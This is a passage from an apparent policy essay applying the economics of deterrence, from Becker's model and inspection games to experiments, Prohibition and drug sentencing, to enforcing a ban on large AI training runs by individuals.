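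Kaplow gives a numerical example in abstract units. If one unit is $50,000, each person starts with $600,000 and each offense does $50,000 of harm. Of these people, 90% would gain $5,000 from the offense and 10% would gain $50,000. Deterring everyone would require a chance of being fined (p) above 3.9%, which is too expensive under the assumed cost of enforcement. The best policy deters only the 90% with the smaller gain, using a p of 0.6% and a fine of $492,000, which is less than the roughly $595,000 they could pay at most.

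So even here the best fine is more than four-fifths of the maximum, and the authorities catch fewer than one offender in a hundred. Kaplow also concedes that the objection disappears if fines have no limit, because the government could then deter everyone. This objection is the weakest one for AI training, because the discomfort of people who attempt a forbidden run matters little if the run could kill people.

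Mistakes about p are more serious. Lucian Bebchuk and Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that extreme penalties may not be best if people do not know their true chance of getting caught. For example, people's estimates of p might be up to half a percentage point too high or too low. If the true p is 50% and F is $100,000, they believe the expected penalty is between $49,500 and $50,500. If p is 1% and F is $5 million, they believe it is between $25,000 and $75,000. The true expected penalty is still $50,000, but someone who would gain $30,000 and thinks p is only 0.5% goes ahead. To be sure of deterring everyone with a gain of up to $50,000, the government would have to double F to $10 million. No penalty will deter people who round 1% down to zero.

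This comparison assumes that people misjudge p by the same number of percentage points under both policies. If they misjudged it by the same proportion instead, the two policies would do equally well. Errors can also help the government, since some people overestimate rare dangers. Buechel, Feess and Muehlheusser (2020) cite evidence that people adjust their beliefs slowly when enforcement changes, but that news reports and official announcements can influence those beliefs. A few well-publicized prosecutions might therefore make p look larger than it is. But if 1,000 people a year break the ban and p is one in a thousand, the government will have only about one case a year to publicize.

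### Inspectors who respond to the penalty

In Becker's model, the government chooses p and sticks to it. Real inspectors decide where to spend their time, and they have less reason to check people who seem too frightened to offend. In *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, Tsebelis (1989) uses the term "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for treating police like the weather, which doesn't respond to what people do. Police may well patrol less when more drivers keep to the speed limit.

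Suppose a check costs an inspector $1,000 and catching a violator is worth $20,000 to him. An owner of suitable hardware would gain $50,000 from a forbidden run and would lose F if the inspector checked. If the owner always complied, the inspector would stop checking, and the owner would then want to violate. If the owner always violated, the inspector would always check, and the owner would want to comply. Neither can settle on one choice, so the only equilibrium is for both to act unpredictably, each with probabilities that leave the other indifferent:

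- The owner violates with probability $1,000 / $20,000 = 5%, because a check then costs exactly as much as it is worth on average.
- The inspector checks with probability $50,000 / F, because a violation then gains the owner exactly as much as it costs on average.

Inspectors check 10% of owners when the penalty is $500,000 and 1% when it is $5 million, but 5% of owners break the law in both cases. The harsher penalty saves money on inspections, as Becker would expect, but does not reduce violations. To do that, the government has to make checks cheaper or catching violators more rewarding. If a check cost $100, the violation rate would fall to 0.5%.

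This result depends on the assumption that the value of catching someone does not depend on F. If inspectors kept the fines they collected, a larger F would make them more eager to check, and owners would violate less. The government could also commit to inspections in advance, for instance with a law requiring a public lottery to select 2% of owners for inspection each year. A $5 million penalty would then deter everyone in the example. In *Are One-Shot, Two-Person Games Enough?* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis 1990), William Bianco objects that police and offenders face each other repeatedly, so a one-shot game is the wrong model. An agency that expects to meet the same owners next year may keep checking even when it finds nothing, to protect its reputation.

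A promise to continue inspections is hard to keep if the ban works, because inspectors who visit thousands of homes and find no illegal training will look wasteful, and a legislature can cut their budget. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* presents another model in which p and the fine are not independent, and more severe punishment may reduce deterrence.

### Too many violators to punish

Suppose instead that an agency always does its best and can find anyone it has time to pursue, but has the staff to punish at most 1,000 people a year. One million people could each gain $50,000 from a forbidden run, and the penalty is $500,000, so a violation pays only if p is below 10%.

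If 5,000 people break the law, p is 20%. Violating is not worth the risk, so they stop. If 20,000 people break the law, p is only 5%. Others see that violating is worth the risk and join in, which lowers p further, until all million people are breaking the law and p is 0.1%. There are two stable outcomes, one in which almost everyone complies and one in which almost everyone violates, with a tipping point at 10,000 violators. Mark Kleiman and Beau Kilmer analyzed this kind of dynamic in a 2009 paper on deterrence.

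Harsher penalties help by raising the tipping point, which equals the agency's capacity multiplied by the penalty F and divided by the gain. A $5 million penalty would raise it to 100,000 violators, and a $50 million penalty would rule out mass violation. But the violator with $200,000 who discounts the future at 10% a year cannot lose $50 million. For him, the fine and an endless prison term together are equivalent to a loss of $1.7 million, which puts the tipping point at 34,000, or 3.4% of the million.

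Kleiman and Kilmer recommend concentrating enforcement. In the example, once everyone is violating, the agency could announce that it will spend the whole year on a single town with 10,000 potential violators. Each of them then faces a p of at least 10%, so they stop. Once the town complies, almost all the agency's capacity is free again, so the agency can add a second town while still threatening the first. In principle, it could bring the whole country into compliance in a hundred steps without punishing many people.

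Lemos and Stein (2010) suggest a related approach called "strategic" enforcement, in which the authorities pursue only the worst offenders at any time, such as the fastest drivers on a road. Those drivers slow down to avoid being the fastest, which exposes the next fastest, who slow down in turn, in what Lemos and Stein call a "cascaded retreat". If regulators pursued only the largest unauthorized runs, violators would have a reason to make theirs smaller, which would restore the marginal deterrence that a flat maximum penalty removes. Both methods require the authorities to see who is violating the rules and by how much, which is easy for speeding but hard for training on a computer in a bedroom.

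### Neighbors who will not report

Authorities often learn of a violation because someone reports it, and the MIRI draft treaty relies on such reports to find small clusters. Suppose three people know about a training run in a garage, and each independently has a 10% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one of them does is 27%, so a penalty of about $185,000 deters a run worth $50,000. If each has only a 1% chance, the combined chance falls to 3%, and the penalty has to be about $1.7 million.

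Daron Acemoglu and Matthew Jackson modeled this connection in a 2017 paper on social norms and law enforcement. In their model, people who obey the law have reasons to report a partner who breaks it. If a law forbids what most people already do, few people obey it, so few report others, and each person has less to fear from breaking it. Larger fines lead those who obey the law to behave more moderately, but lead those who break it to go further. Acemoglu and Jackson conclude that a law that strongly conflicts with custom can backfire, and that tightening the rules gradually can work better because behavior has time to adjust.

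A very harsh penalty could also discourage reports. Someone might report a roommate who faces a fine, but not one who faces 30 years in prison. The government could offer a share of the fine as a reward for reporting, and even a small percentage of a large fine could be a considerable sum if the violator can pay it.

A ban on training AI models with 10^24 FLOP or more would conflict with no widespread norm today, because hardly anyone does such training at home. If the limit fell each year to keep up with better training methods, it would eventually cover work that students and hobbyists do openly. Yearly reductions would follow Acemoglu and Jackson's advice to tighten laws gradually, but for norms to support the ban, a violator's friends would still have to believe that the smaller run was dangerous.

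### Why rare, ruinous punishment is uncommon

The economist Serge-Christophe Kolm summed up Becker's result as hanging offenders with probability zero. *An extension of the Becker proposition to non-expected utility theory* (Dhami and al-Nowaihi, 2011) surveys explanations for why governments do not do this. Besides uncollectible fines and offenders' attitudes to risk, it lists corruption, public ideas of fairness, and offenders whom no fine would deter. A harsher penalty encourages corruption by raising the bribe a violator will offer. In the example, a violator who faces a $50,000 fine will pay an officer up to $50,000 to look away, but one who faces ruin and 30 years in prison will offer everything he owns.

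Dhami and al-Nowaihi also tested whether the problem lies in Becker's account of how people decide. His model is based on expected utility theory, which experiments have repeatedly contradicted. Dhami and al-Nowaihi say the theory's predictions about tax evasion can be wrong by a factor of up to 100. They consider two alternatives. In rank-dependent utility, people give some probabilities more or less weight than they deserve. Cumulative prospect theory adds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point and feel losses more strongly. Becker's case for harsh, rare punishment holds under both theories, so the explanation has to come from the other obstacles. But they note that most work on those obstacles still assumes expected utility and may need rechecking.

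For goods that millions of people own, the strongest objections to the harshest penalty are limited wealth, fixed enforcement capacity and the loss of informants. As ownership spreads from companies to households, the typical violator has less to lose, the same number of investigators must cover more people, and the violation seems more ordinary. These problems also make each other worse. In the capacity example, F can be at most $1.7 million for a violator with $200,000, so p must be at least 2.9%. If a million people were willing to break the ban, the agency would need the capacity to convict about 29,000 of them a year to rule out mass violation, compared with about 290 if only 10,000 were willing.

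The number of people willing and able to train a forbidden model therefore matters more than the number who own the hardware. Running a published training method takes less skill than improving one, so the people who can run one probably outnumber the researchers whose work Scher and colleagues would restrict.

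## Experiments on whether certainty or severity deters

In economic theory, whether a government should raise p, the chance of punishment, or F, its size, depends on how people feel about risk and whether they know the odds. Criminologists mostly favor raising p. A research review from NSI (2024) ranks the likelihood of punishment as the strongest influence on whether people obey, its speed second and its severity last. Much of the evidence for that ranking comes from crime statistics, which are hard to interpret. Cities with a lot of crime tend to hire more police, which can make the police look ineffective, and the statistics leave out crimes that victims never report. Experiments show cause and effect more clearly because the researcher sets p and F, but the stakes are small and most participants are students.

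### Games with a fixed expected penalty

Friesen (2009), in *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, had 139 University of Queensland students make 30 decisions each. In each round, a student could pay to comply with a regulation or keep the money and risk an inspection and a fine. Friesen compared rounds that had the same p × F but different values of p and F. The students earned about 30 Australian dollars on average, part of which depended on one randomly chosen round.

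Severity deterred the students more than certainty did. In rounds where breaking the rule paid on average, raising the chance of being fined (p) by 10 percentage points, while cutting the fine to keep the expected fine the same, reduced compliance by about 8 percentage points. Becker's theory predicts this for people who dislike risk, as 83% of the students did in a separate set of lottery choices. The result is less clear at low values of p. In the rounds below, compliance always cost $5.

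| Expected fine | p | Fine | Students who complied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $2 | 10% | $20 | 21% |
| $2 | 20% | $10 | 19% |
| $4 | 20% | $20 | 33% |
| $4 | 40% | $10 | 49% |
| $4 | 60% | $6.67 | 17% |
| $4 | 80% | $5 | 17% |
| $6 | 30% | $20 | 79% |
| $6 | 60% | $10 | 81% |
| $6 | 80% | $7.50 | 68% |

Students complied more when they faced a 40% chance of a $10 fine than a 20% chance of a $20 fine, and compliance did not differ significantly between a 10% and a 20% chance. Larger but less likely fines deterred better mainly when compared with the most likely fines, which were very small. A student who faces an 80% chance of a $5 fine has no reason to spend $5 on complying, because getting caught costs no more than that. A government that caught 80% of violators would be unlikely to set such a low penalty.

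In *Theft and Deterrence*, Harbaugh, Mocan and Visser (2011) let 116 high school and college students in Oregon steal real money from anonymous classmates, up to $8 at a time. Each student chose from 13 lists of possible thefts. On most lists, the chance of getting caught ranged from 25% to 75%, and a caught thief had to return the money and pay a fine of up to $5.70. The instructions used the words "criminal" and "victim", yet 47% of the students stole something from every list.

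Here p and F had similar effects. A 1% rise in p reduced stealing by about 0.4%, and a 1% rise in the fine reduced it by about 0.3%. Harbaugh and colleagues write that the fine mattered more, but their figures show a slightly larger effect for p.

Their results on how p and F combine are less favorable to a ban with a tiny p. Adding $1 to the fine reduced the probability of stealing by 3.2 percentage points when p was 35% and by 9.8 points when p was 65%. If people cared only about p × F, the second figure should have been about 5.9. The effect of raising the fine therefore fell more than proportionally with p. A straight line through the two results implies that raising the fine would have no effect once p fell to roughly 20%, but that estimate is unreliable because the experiment has almost no data below 25%.

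Students may also differ from people who break laws for a living. Friesen describes a 1995 experiment in which Michael Block and Vernon Gerety had students and prisoners play a price-fixing game. The students responded more to the severity of the fine, and the prisoners more to its certainty. Becker's theory predicts this result if criminals enjoy risk, but the two groups gave similar answers when Block and Gerety asked them hypothetical questions about risk. Later laboratory work gives Becker's explanation only partial support. Risk-averse participants responded more to severity, as the theory predicts, but risk-seeking participants responded more to certainty only when the penalty was so heavy and frequent that the offense lost money on average.

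*The certainty versus the severity of punishment, repeat offenders, and stigmatization* (Mungan, 2017) shows theoretically how stigma can produce the gap between experiments and criminologists' beliefs. A convicted person may lose a job or a reputation on top of the official penalty. If the fine is $5,000 and the lost reputation is worth $20,000, doubling the probability of punishment doubles the expected loss, while doubling the fine raises it by only 20%. Anonymous laboratory games leave out stigma, which would matter a lot to an engineer with a career in AI and less to someone who isn't well known.

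Uncertainty can also deter people. In a laboratory game about driving, 125 students earned $1.00 by speeding or $0.60 by keeping to the limit. Speeders faced either a one-in-three chance of a 90-cent fine or a two-in-three chance of a 45-cent fine, so the fine averaged 30 cents in both cases. Students sped less when they did not know which of these would apply.

### One large gamble or many small ones

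In most of these games, the researcher told people the odds, but outside the laboratory people often learn them by breaking a rule and seeing what happens. Kinneret Teodorescu of the Technion, an Israeli university, and three colleagues studied this in four experiments with 816 people, who could repeatedly earn more money by reporting a false result. Technion Canada's *On Violations, Enforcement, and Deterrence* reports that nobody checked the answers at first, and that the researchers then announced random checks, with frequent small fines for one group and rare large fines for the other.

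Frequent small fines reduced cheating more than rare large fines with the same expected penalty. The difference was largest among people who had cheated most when nobody was checking. It was also larger at low inspection rates and disappeared at moderate ones, which may be why Friesen, who mostly used moderate and high rates, did not find it. When the inspection rate was below 10%, raising it by a few percentage points drastically reduced violations.

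Teodorescu's explanation is that people decide by recalling a few similar occasions. If each violation has a 20% chance of being fined, someone who remembers the last five violations has a 67% chance of remembering at least one fine. If the chance of a fine is 1%, that falls to 5%, however large the fine. Announcing the size of the fine in advance did not change the result.

People who face a rare danger only once, and know it from a description, tend to give it too much weight. *Toward a general theoretical framework for judgment and decision-making* contrasts these one-off choices with repeated choices with feedback, where people give rare events too little weight. In an experiment that *Humans as intuitive classifiers* cites, 83% of participants preferred a certain loss of 5 to a one-in-1,000 chance of losing 5,000. The average loss is the same, so the rare, harsh penalty frightened these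 people more. But the paper warns against designing punishments around such results, because frequent gentle penalties tend to work better in practice. In one of its examples, exam supervisors moved students who looked around to the front row, and put off drawing up the seating map that could have supported harsher punishment later.

A forbidden training run could resemble either situation. Someone planning a single two-year run decides once and might well be deterred by a small chance of ruin. A hobbyist who trains small models every week, after the FLOP limit has fallen far enough to cover them, regularly sees runs go unpunished. If p is 0.1% per run, there is a 90% chance that 100 runs in a row go unpunished.

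### What people know about p and F

The threat of punishment can deter only people who know about it. In 2005, Gary Kleck and colleagues published a survey of 1,500 residents of 54 large urban counties in the United States. They compared residents' beliefs about arrests, convictions and sentences with the actual figures for their counties and found almost no correlation. People in counties that punished more offenders, or punished them more harshly, did not seem to believe that punishment there was more likely or more severe.

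A law can deter more people at first if they overestimate the chance of arrest. Lance Lochner reported in 2007 that young Americans greatly overestimated this chance for crimes such as car theft. But those who committed crimes without getting arrested lowered their estimates, while those who were arrested raised them. When p is low, the people who estimate it most accurately are therefore likely to be those who have already broken the law.

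*Opening the Black Box* (Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach, 2026) tested whether people take a higher penalty as a sign of stricter enforcement, using 675 participants in groups of three. One player in each group could take money meant for the German Red Cross, knowing the penalty but not p. The other two controlled enforcement, except in a version where a computer drew the penalty at random. When players chose the penalty themselves, higher penalties came with higher values of p. But the potential takers' estimates of p stayed about the same whether the penalty was 100 points or 1,900, even though they earned a bonus for guessing correctly.

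So a legislature that raises F cannot count on people to infer a higher p. It would have to increase inspections and tell people about them.

Getting a speeding ticket teaches drivers about enforcement directly. In one setting, a ticket reduced drivers' rate of speeding by about a third, and the effect lasted at least two years, while a larger fine added little. In another, a 10% larger fine reduced the driver's speeding offenses over the next year by only 1.3%. Penalties do seem to matter once the authorities know who the offender is. Dusek, Pardo and Traxler (2020), in *Salience, Incentives, and Timely Compliance*, randomly varied the wording of 80,000 speeding tickets. Stressing the penalty for late payment made people more likely to pay, but stressing only the deadline did not. The tickets named these drivers, so they had little hope of going unnoticed.

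### Television licenses in Austria

The field trials closest to a rule about household computers concern televisions. Austrian households with a television or radio had to register and pay a broadcasting fee. To find evaders, the collection agency compared its list of payers with the register of residents, then wrote to households missing from its list or sent inspectors to them.

Fellner, Sausgruber and Traxler (2011), in *Testing Enforcement Strategies in the Field*, varied the text of letters to more than 50,000 suspected evaders. About 7% of those who received a standard letter registered within 50 days, compared with under 1% of a group that got no letter. Stressing the high risk of detection raised the figure by roughly one percentage point. Neither moral appeals nor information about how many other people paid had an effect overall.

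Most of the effect therefore came from getting any letter, which showed people that the agency had noticed them. The more explicit threat added only a little. Even with the most effective letter, more than 90% of recipients had not registered after 50 days, though some of them may not have owned a television.

Johannes Rincke and Christian Traxler studied the inspectors in a 2011 paper. Inspectors may visit more homes where evasion is rising, so simply comparing towns would be misleading. Rincke and Traxler instead used snowfall, which kept inspectors off the roads for reasons unrelated to evasion. For every three evaders that inspectors caught, one more household in the area registered without a visit. Similarly, later work on the letters found that households that had not received one were more likely to register when close neighbors had.

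If news of detected illegal AI training spread by word of mouth in the same way, catching 300 violators would lead another 100 to comply. The effect may be smaller, however. Nearly every home has a television, so a home without a license is suspicious, and neighbors have reason to think the inspector could visit them next. By contrast, most people with a powerful graphics card use it for games. If only one owner in 10,000 trained a forbidden model, random visits to owners would rarely find a violator, and few neighbors would see an arrest as a warning to themselves.

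### Quick, mild punishment on probation

The best-known attempt to replace severity with certainty is HOPE, a probation program that Judge Steven Alm started in Hawaii in 2004. On ordinary probation, an offender could fail many drug tests before a judge sent him to prison for years. Under HOPE, probationers took frequent random drug tests and went to jail promptly, usually for a few days, after any violation.

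Angela Hawken and Mark Kleiman evaluated HOPE in a randomized trial with 493 probationers. Within a year, police arrested 21% of the HOPE group for a new crime, compared with 47% of the group on ordinary probation. The HOPE group failed 13% of its drug tests, while the other group failed 46%. HOPE probationers also spent about half as many days in prison, so the policy appeared to reduce both crime and punishment.

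The US Justice Department then funded a larger trial with about 1,500 probationers in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas. Pamela Lattimore and colleagues reported in 2016 that HOPE did not significantly reduce arrests overall, although there were fewer drug arrests. At some sites, judges revoked probation more often under HOPE. Alm argued that the other sites had copied the sanctions without the close working relationships between judges, officers and probationers, but the evaluators thought the sites had followed the model well.

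The failed replication suggests that a high p does not always make up for a low F. Many of the probationers had drug problems, though, which a few days in jail may not overcome. A company deciding whether to train a forbidden model is more likely to respond to incentives. Probation officers also had a big advantage over anyone enforcing a ban on AI training, because they already knew whom to test and could order that person to come in.

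### Longer sentences

Natural experiments occur when a law or an accident changes the punishment for some people but not for others who are otherwise similar. Researchers can use them to study larger penalties than they could impose in a laboratory.

In July 2006, Italy cut up to three years off prisoners' sentences and released more than 20,000 people. Anyone who committed another serious crime within five years would have to serve the canceled part of the old sentence on top of the new one. Two people with the same conviction could therefore face different penalties for reoffending because they had started their sentences at different times. Francesco Drago, Roberto Galbiati and Pietro Vertova found in 2009 that each extra month of canceled sentence reduced reoffending in the first seven months after release by 0.16 percentage points. They estimated that a 10% longer expected sentence reduced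 reoffending by about 7%. This is strong evidence that severity can deter, but these people had just left prison and knew exactly how many extra months they would serve if they reoffended.

The results from Florida are much weaker. Courts there treat offenders as adults from their 18th birthday, which more than triples the expected time behind bars. David Lee and Justin McCrary found that offending fell by only about 2% at that birthday, a change too small to distinguish from chance. They concluded that young offenders are extremely impatient or shortsighted. Young offenders may also not know how much the punishment increases. Randi Hjalmarsson found in 2009 that when young Americans reached the age of adult responsibility, their estimate of the chance of jail for car theft rose by only about 5 percentage points, less than the real change.

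California's three-strikes law is the closest of these cases to a maximum penalty. From 1994, a third felony conviction could bring a sentence of 25 years to life if the first two were for serious or violent crimes. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok compared people with two such convictions with people who had stood trial for two such crimes but had only one conviction that counted as a strike. They estimated in a 2007 paper that the law reduced felony arrests among people with two strikes by 17% to 20%, at a cost of about $148,000 in extra imprisonment for each crime prevented. The modest effect fits the earlier calculation that the later years of a long sentence add little for someone who discounts the future at 10% a year.

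In a 2008 study, Radha Iyengar found a similar overall reduction, but offenders who already had two strikes became more likely to choose violent crimes, since a minor felony could now bring almost the same punishment as a serious one. Stigler had predicted this failure of marginal deterrence. Some offenders also moved their crimes to neighboring states with milder laws. Very severe penalties for AI training in one country could likewise push some violators to rent hardware abroad.

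Companies do not clearly respond better to severity. *Regulation enforcement* examined American mines between 2004 and 2009, when the government raised penalties for safety violations. Higher penalties did not improve safety at the existing rate of inspections, but more inspections at the higher penalties significantly reduced accidents. By contrast, *Environmental Management Responses to Punishment* (Friesen and Earnhart, 2012) found that facilities subject to environmental rules were equally sensitive to the size and likelihood of fines.

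### More police, and juries that convict

Aaron Chalfin and Justin McCrary concluded in a 2017 review that there is better evidence that more police reduce crime than that longer sentences do. In separate work on American cities, they estimated that a 10% increase in police reduces violent crime by about 3.4% and property crime by about 1.7%. Chalfin and others estimated in a 2022 paper that hiring 10 to 17 more officers prevents one homicide a year.

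These figures may not measure only the effect of a higher p, because police can also physically block a crime. After a terrorist attack in Buenos Aires in 1994, the government posted guards outside Jewish institutions. Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky found that car thefts fell by about 75% on the guarded blocks but did not fall one or two blocks away. A thief could see the guard and go elsewhere. An inspector inside a data center might have a similar effect on the staff there, but nobody can post a guard beside every home computer.

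Harsh penalties can also lower p through the courts, as Andreoni's model of reluctant juries predicts. Anna Bindler and Randi Hjalmarsson tested this in 2018 using records of trials between 1715 and 1900 at the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court. Parliament abolished the death penalty for different crimes at different times, so Bindler and Hjalmarsson could compare verdicts for crimes that had just stopped carrying it with verdicts for other crimes over the same years. Juries convicted more often once the defendant no longer faced hanging. While stealing goods above a certain value was still punishable by death, some juries declared that the goods were worth less.

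No current proposal would impose the death penalty for training a model, but some modern jurors might still find 30 years in prison excessive for running software at home, particularly if the model had harmed nobody.

### Detection rates near zero

Most experiments that vary both p and F use a p far above what a ban on home training might have to rely on. Friesen's lowest p was 10%, and the lowest in Friehe and colleagues' experiment was 25%. Harbaugh and colleagues included one list with a 5% chance of getting caught, but the fine was ten cents. Experiments on cheating have given mixed results, as Mahasuweerachai and SrungBoonmee (2021) note. In one with a lower p, participants reported their own scores on a five-minute quiz. When researchers checked only 1% of the scores, harsher punishment made no visible difference to cheating. More frequent checks brought cheating closer to the level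 under complete monitoring.

The best field evidence comes from Fresno, California, where smart meters can record every breach of the city's water rules. Browne, Gazze and colleagues (2023), in *Man vs. Machine*, randomly assigned households to automated enforcement or ordinary inspections, and to different fines. The city punished 14% of households under automated enforcement, compared with 0.1% under inspections. Automation reduced violations by 17% and water use by 3%, but larger fines had little effect. Automation also increased customer complaints by 1,102%, and the city canceled it.

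The quiz and the Fresno trial do not refute Becker, because their fines were small, though taken at face value they suggest that severity is useless when p is very small. If a household has a one-in-1,000 chance of a $100 fine, its expected penalty is ten cents. Doubling the fine adds only another ten cents, which a perfectly rational household would ignore. Testing Becker's proposal would take a fine thousands of times larger, which researchers cannot impose on participants.

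No study here combines a p below 1% with a penalty that would ruin the offender. The California and Italian laws carried long sentences, but for crimes that police solve much more than 1% of the time. The survey in which 83% preferred the certain loss used a probability below 1%, but it involved a single hypothetical choice. Extreme penalties might therefore deter someone who knows about them and is considering one large training run. For people who make many small runs, Teodorescu's experiments are more relevant, and they suggest that raising p from 1% to 5% would deter more than multiplying F by five.

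Even the successful policies left many violations. Automated enforcement in Fresno prevented about one in six, and the threat of 25 years to life reduced felony arrests by about a fifth among Californians with two serious convictions. Software engineers with good jobs may be easier to deter than that group, but none of these policies came close to the complete deterrence that the MIRI treaty would need.

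## Alcohol and drug prohibition

For a century, governments have tested severe penalties outside the laboratory by threatening sellers of alcohol and drugs with long prison terms for sales that police seldom see. Buyer and seller both want the sale, so neither has a reason to report it. An unauthorized training run is similar because everyone involved wants it to finish and the people it might harm do not know about it.

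### Drinking under Prohibition

From January 1920 to December 1933, the United States banned making, transporting and selling alcoholic drinks, though not drinking them. Under the Volstead Act, the original enforcement law, a first conviction could bring a fine of up to $1,000 and six months in prison, according to the University of Illinois Library's *Amendments & Statutes*.

Because nobody kept sales figures for illegal liquor, Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel used a 1991 paper to estimate consumption from deaths caused by cirrhosis and alcoholism, arrests for drunkenness, and hospital admissions for alcoholic psychosis. Consumption fell to about 30% of its pre-Prohibition level when Prohibition began, then climbed to 60–70% within several years. It stayed near that level just after repeal and took roughly another decade to recover fully.

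Uncertainty about enforcement may explain part of the early drop. The Wickersham Commission, which President Hoover appointed, says in its *Report on the Enforcement of the Prohibition Laws of the United States* (1931) that lawbreakers were cautious at first because they did not know how far enforcement would reach. Soon after 1921 they discovered that breaking the law was easy. Production methods, and public knowledge of them, then improved faster than enforcement did, much as training methods that need less compute could undermine a FLOP limit.

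Miron (1999) is more skeptical. In *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, he concludes that Prohibition had only a modest effect on drinking and may even have increased it. Many states already had their own bans before 1920, and wartime rules restricted brewing and distilling, so a simple before-and-after comparison can overstate the effect of national Prohibition. One possible explanation he offers is that prices rose little because black-market suppliers evaded regulations and taxes at low cost. The Cato Institute, a think tank critical of prohibition, instead cites price increases of more than 700% for beer and 270% for spirits, and argues that sellers switched to spirits because a compact product is easier to hide. Violators of a training ban would have a similar reason to prefer methods that need fewer chips.

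### Ten times the maximum penalty

In March 1929, the U.S. Congress (1929) passed the Jones Act, which raised the maximum penalty for making, transporting or selling liquor to five years in prison, a $10,000 fine, or both. Each limit was ten times the Volstead Act's limit for a first offense. Congress told judges to distinguish casual or slight violations from habitual or commercial ones.

The courts never imposed anything like ten times the punishment. The Federal Judicial Center's *Prohibition in the Federal Courts* reports that federal criminal cases had already risen from about 17,000 a year before the First World War to about 75,000 during Prohibition, while the number of district judgeships grew by only 46%. Prosecutors could not try so many people, so they offered light sentences in return for guilty pleas. In the year to June 1930, the first full year under the Jones Act, more than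 eight in nine liquor convictions came from guilty pleas. The Wickersham Commission found that 41.4% of convictions in the federal courts as a whole led to imprisonment, but only 3.9% to 6.3% did in three congested urban districts. Even if every prison term in those districts had been the full five years, a convicted seller's expected sentence would have been only about two to four months.

The Commission called criminal prosecution a "feeble deterrent" and noted that organized traffickers treated protecting their employees as an ordinary business cost. Its account fits the earlier model of an agency with a fixed capacity to punish. Reluctant juries probably mattered less than that limited capacity. *Crime in America*, a newspaper summary of Justice Department figures for fiscal 1929, lists 47,100 Prohibition convictions, including 43,183 guilty pleas, along with 1,477 acquittals and an average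 prison sentence of 147 days. Courts therefore acquitted about 27% of the defendants who were tried to a verdict, but few defendants needed to risk a trial.

Congress soon eased the Jones Act's penalties for small sales. In 1930, Time magazine described a bill to exempt small, casual sales from those penalties so that lower officials could try them. An amendment of January 1931, which the court discussed in *Hurwitz v. United States*, cut the maximum for selling a gallon or less to $500, six months in jail, or both, except for habitual offenders and some others. The harsher maximum for small sales had lasted less than two years. Its effect on drinking is hard to isolate because the Depression began the year it took effect and left people with less to spend.

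Ohio had meanwhile tried to give its enforcers a stronger incentive. It let village courts hear liquor cases from anywhere in the county and gave the judge and the village a share of the fines. One village funded itself by prosecuting people from nearby Cincinnati. The Supreme Court struck down the arrangement in 1927 because it gave judges a financial interest in convicting. In the inspection model, letting enforcers keep fines reduces violations, but in Ohio it also gave courts a reason to convict innocent people.

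### New York's mandatory sentences

In 1973, New York adopted Governor Nelson Rockefeller's drug laws, which set minimum sentences and restricted plea bargaining to stop judges and prosecutors from reducing punishments. A person caught with a few ounces of narcotics could receive 15 years to life, which Time's *New York's Rockefeller Drug Laws* compares to the sentence for second-degree murder.

The official evaluation, the Joint Committee on New York Drug Law Evaluation's *The Nation's Toughest Drug Law* (1978, first published in 1977), found that heroin use in New York City was as widespread in mid-1976 as before the law. Among people convicted of drug felonies, the share sentenced to prison or jail rose from about a third to more than half. But a smaller share of arrests led to indictments and convictions, so the chance that an arrest led to incarceration stayed at about 11%. Defendants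 who faced mandatory terms also insisted on trials more often, and drug cases in the city took nearly twice as long even though the state had added dozens of judges.

Manning (1977), in *Criminal Justice*, a conference report from the same evaluation project, concluded that the data neither supported nor refuted the idea that harsh penalties deter, because the state had failed to enforce them. That is a fair conclusion about Becker's theory, but a legislature deciding whether to rely on harsh penalties still has to consider whether its own courts would enforce them better. Unlicensed AI training might produce far fewer cases than heroin did, in which case the courts could probably handle them.

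### The expected penalty for one sale

For a single offense, p is smaller than yearly arrest figures suggest. In a 1990 RAND report on street dealers in Washington, D.C., Peter Reuter, Robert MacCoun and Patrick Murphy estimated that each year a regular dealer had about a 22% chance of imprisonment, a 7% chance of serious injury and a 1.4% chance of being killed.

If such a dealer made 1,000 sales a year, each sale carried about a 1-in-4,500 chance of prison. If the term was 18 months and each year in prison was as bad for him as losing $30,000, then F was $45,000 and the expected penalty was $10 per sale.

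The risk to users was also tiny. In 2007, American police made about 775,000 arrests for marijuana possession, and about 25 million people used the drug, or roughly one arrest for every 32 users. If the average user took marijuana on 100 days a year, the chance of arrest per day of use was about 1 in 3,200. If an arrest cost $3,000 in fines, legal fees and lost work, the expected penalty would be about 94 cents per day of use.

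### How sellers pass on the risk

In a 1986 paper, *Risks and Prices*, Peter Reuter and Mark Kleiman explained how these expected penalties affect a market. A dealer keeps selling only if the price covers the drug, his time and the risks he runs. Competition keeps the price from rising much above that level. If c is the cost of a sale apart from legal punishment, the price P is:

P = c + p × F

A harsher penalty therefore works like a tax. It can reduce sales without driving every dealer out of business, because those who remain charge more and some customers buy less. The Washington dealers earned about $30 an hour selling drugs, roughly four times their pay in legal jobs, which fits the idea that the extra money compensated them for risk.

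The table below applies this to the $10 expected penalty, with other costs of $20 per sale. It assumes that p stays the same, that dealers dislike every year in prison equally, and that each 1% rise in price reduces sales by about 0.5%.

| Prison term | Expected penalty per sale | Price | Sales | Total spending | Total prison time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18 months | $10 | $30 | 1,000,000 | $30.0 million | 333 years |
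| 3 years | $20 | $40 | 866,000 | $34.6 million | 577 years |
| 6 years | $40 | $60 | 707,000 | $42.4 million | 943 years |

Quadrupling the sentence cuts sales by about 29%. That could be worthwhile for heroin, where fewer doses usually mean less harm, but it would be a poor result for a government that believes a single forbidden model could cause a catastrophe.

A company that sold access to an illegal AI model could charge its customers more to cover the risk of punishment in the same way. Someone who trains a model for his own use has no customers, so he bears the whole expected penalty himself, and Becker's original account describes him better.

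### Fifteen times as many drug prisoners

In *An empirical analysis of imprisoning drug offenders*, Kuziemko and Levitt (2004) report that the number of people in US prisons for drug offenses rose 15-fold between 1980 and 2000. They compared cocaine prices across cities and years, using federal records of drug purchases and seizures, and estimated that harsher and more likely punishment since 1985 had raised those prices by 5–15%.

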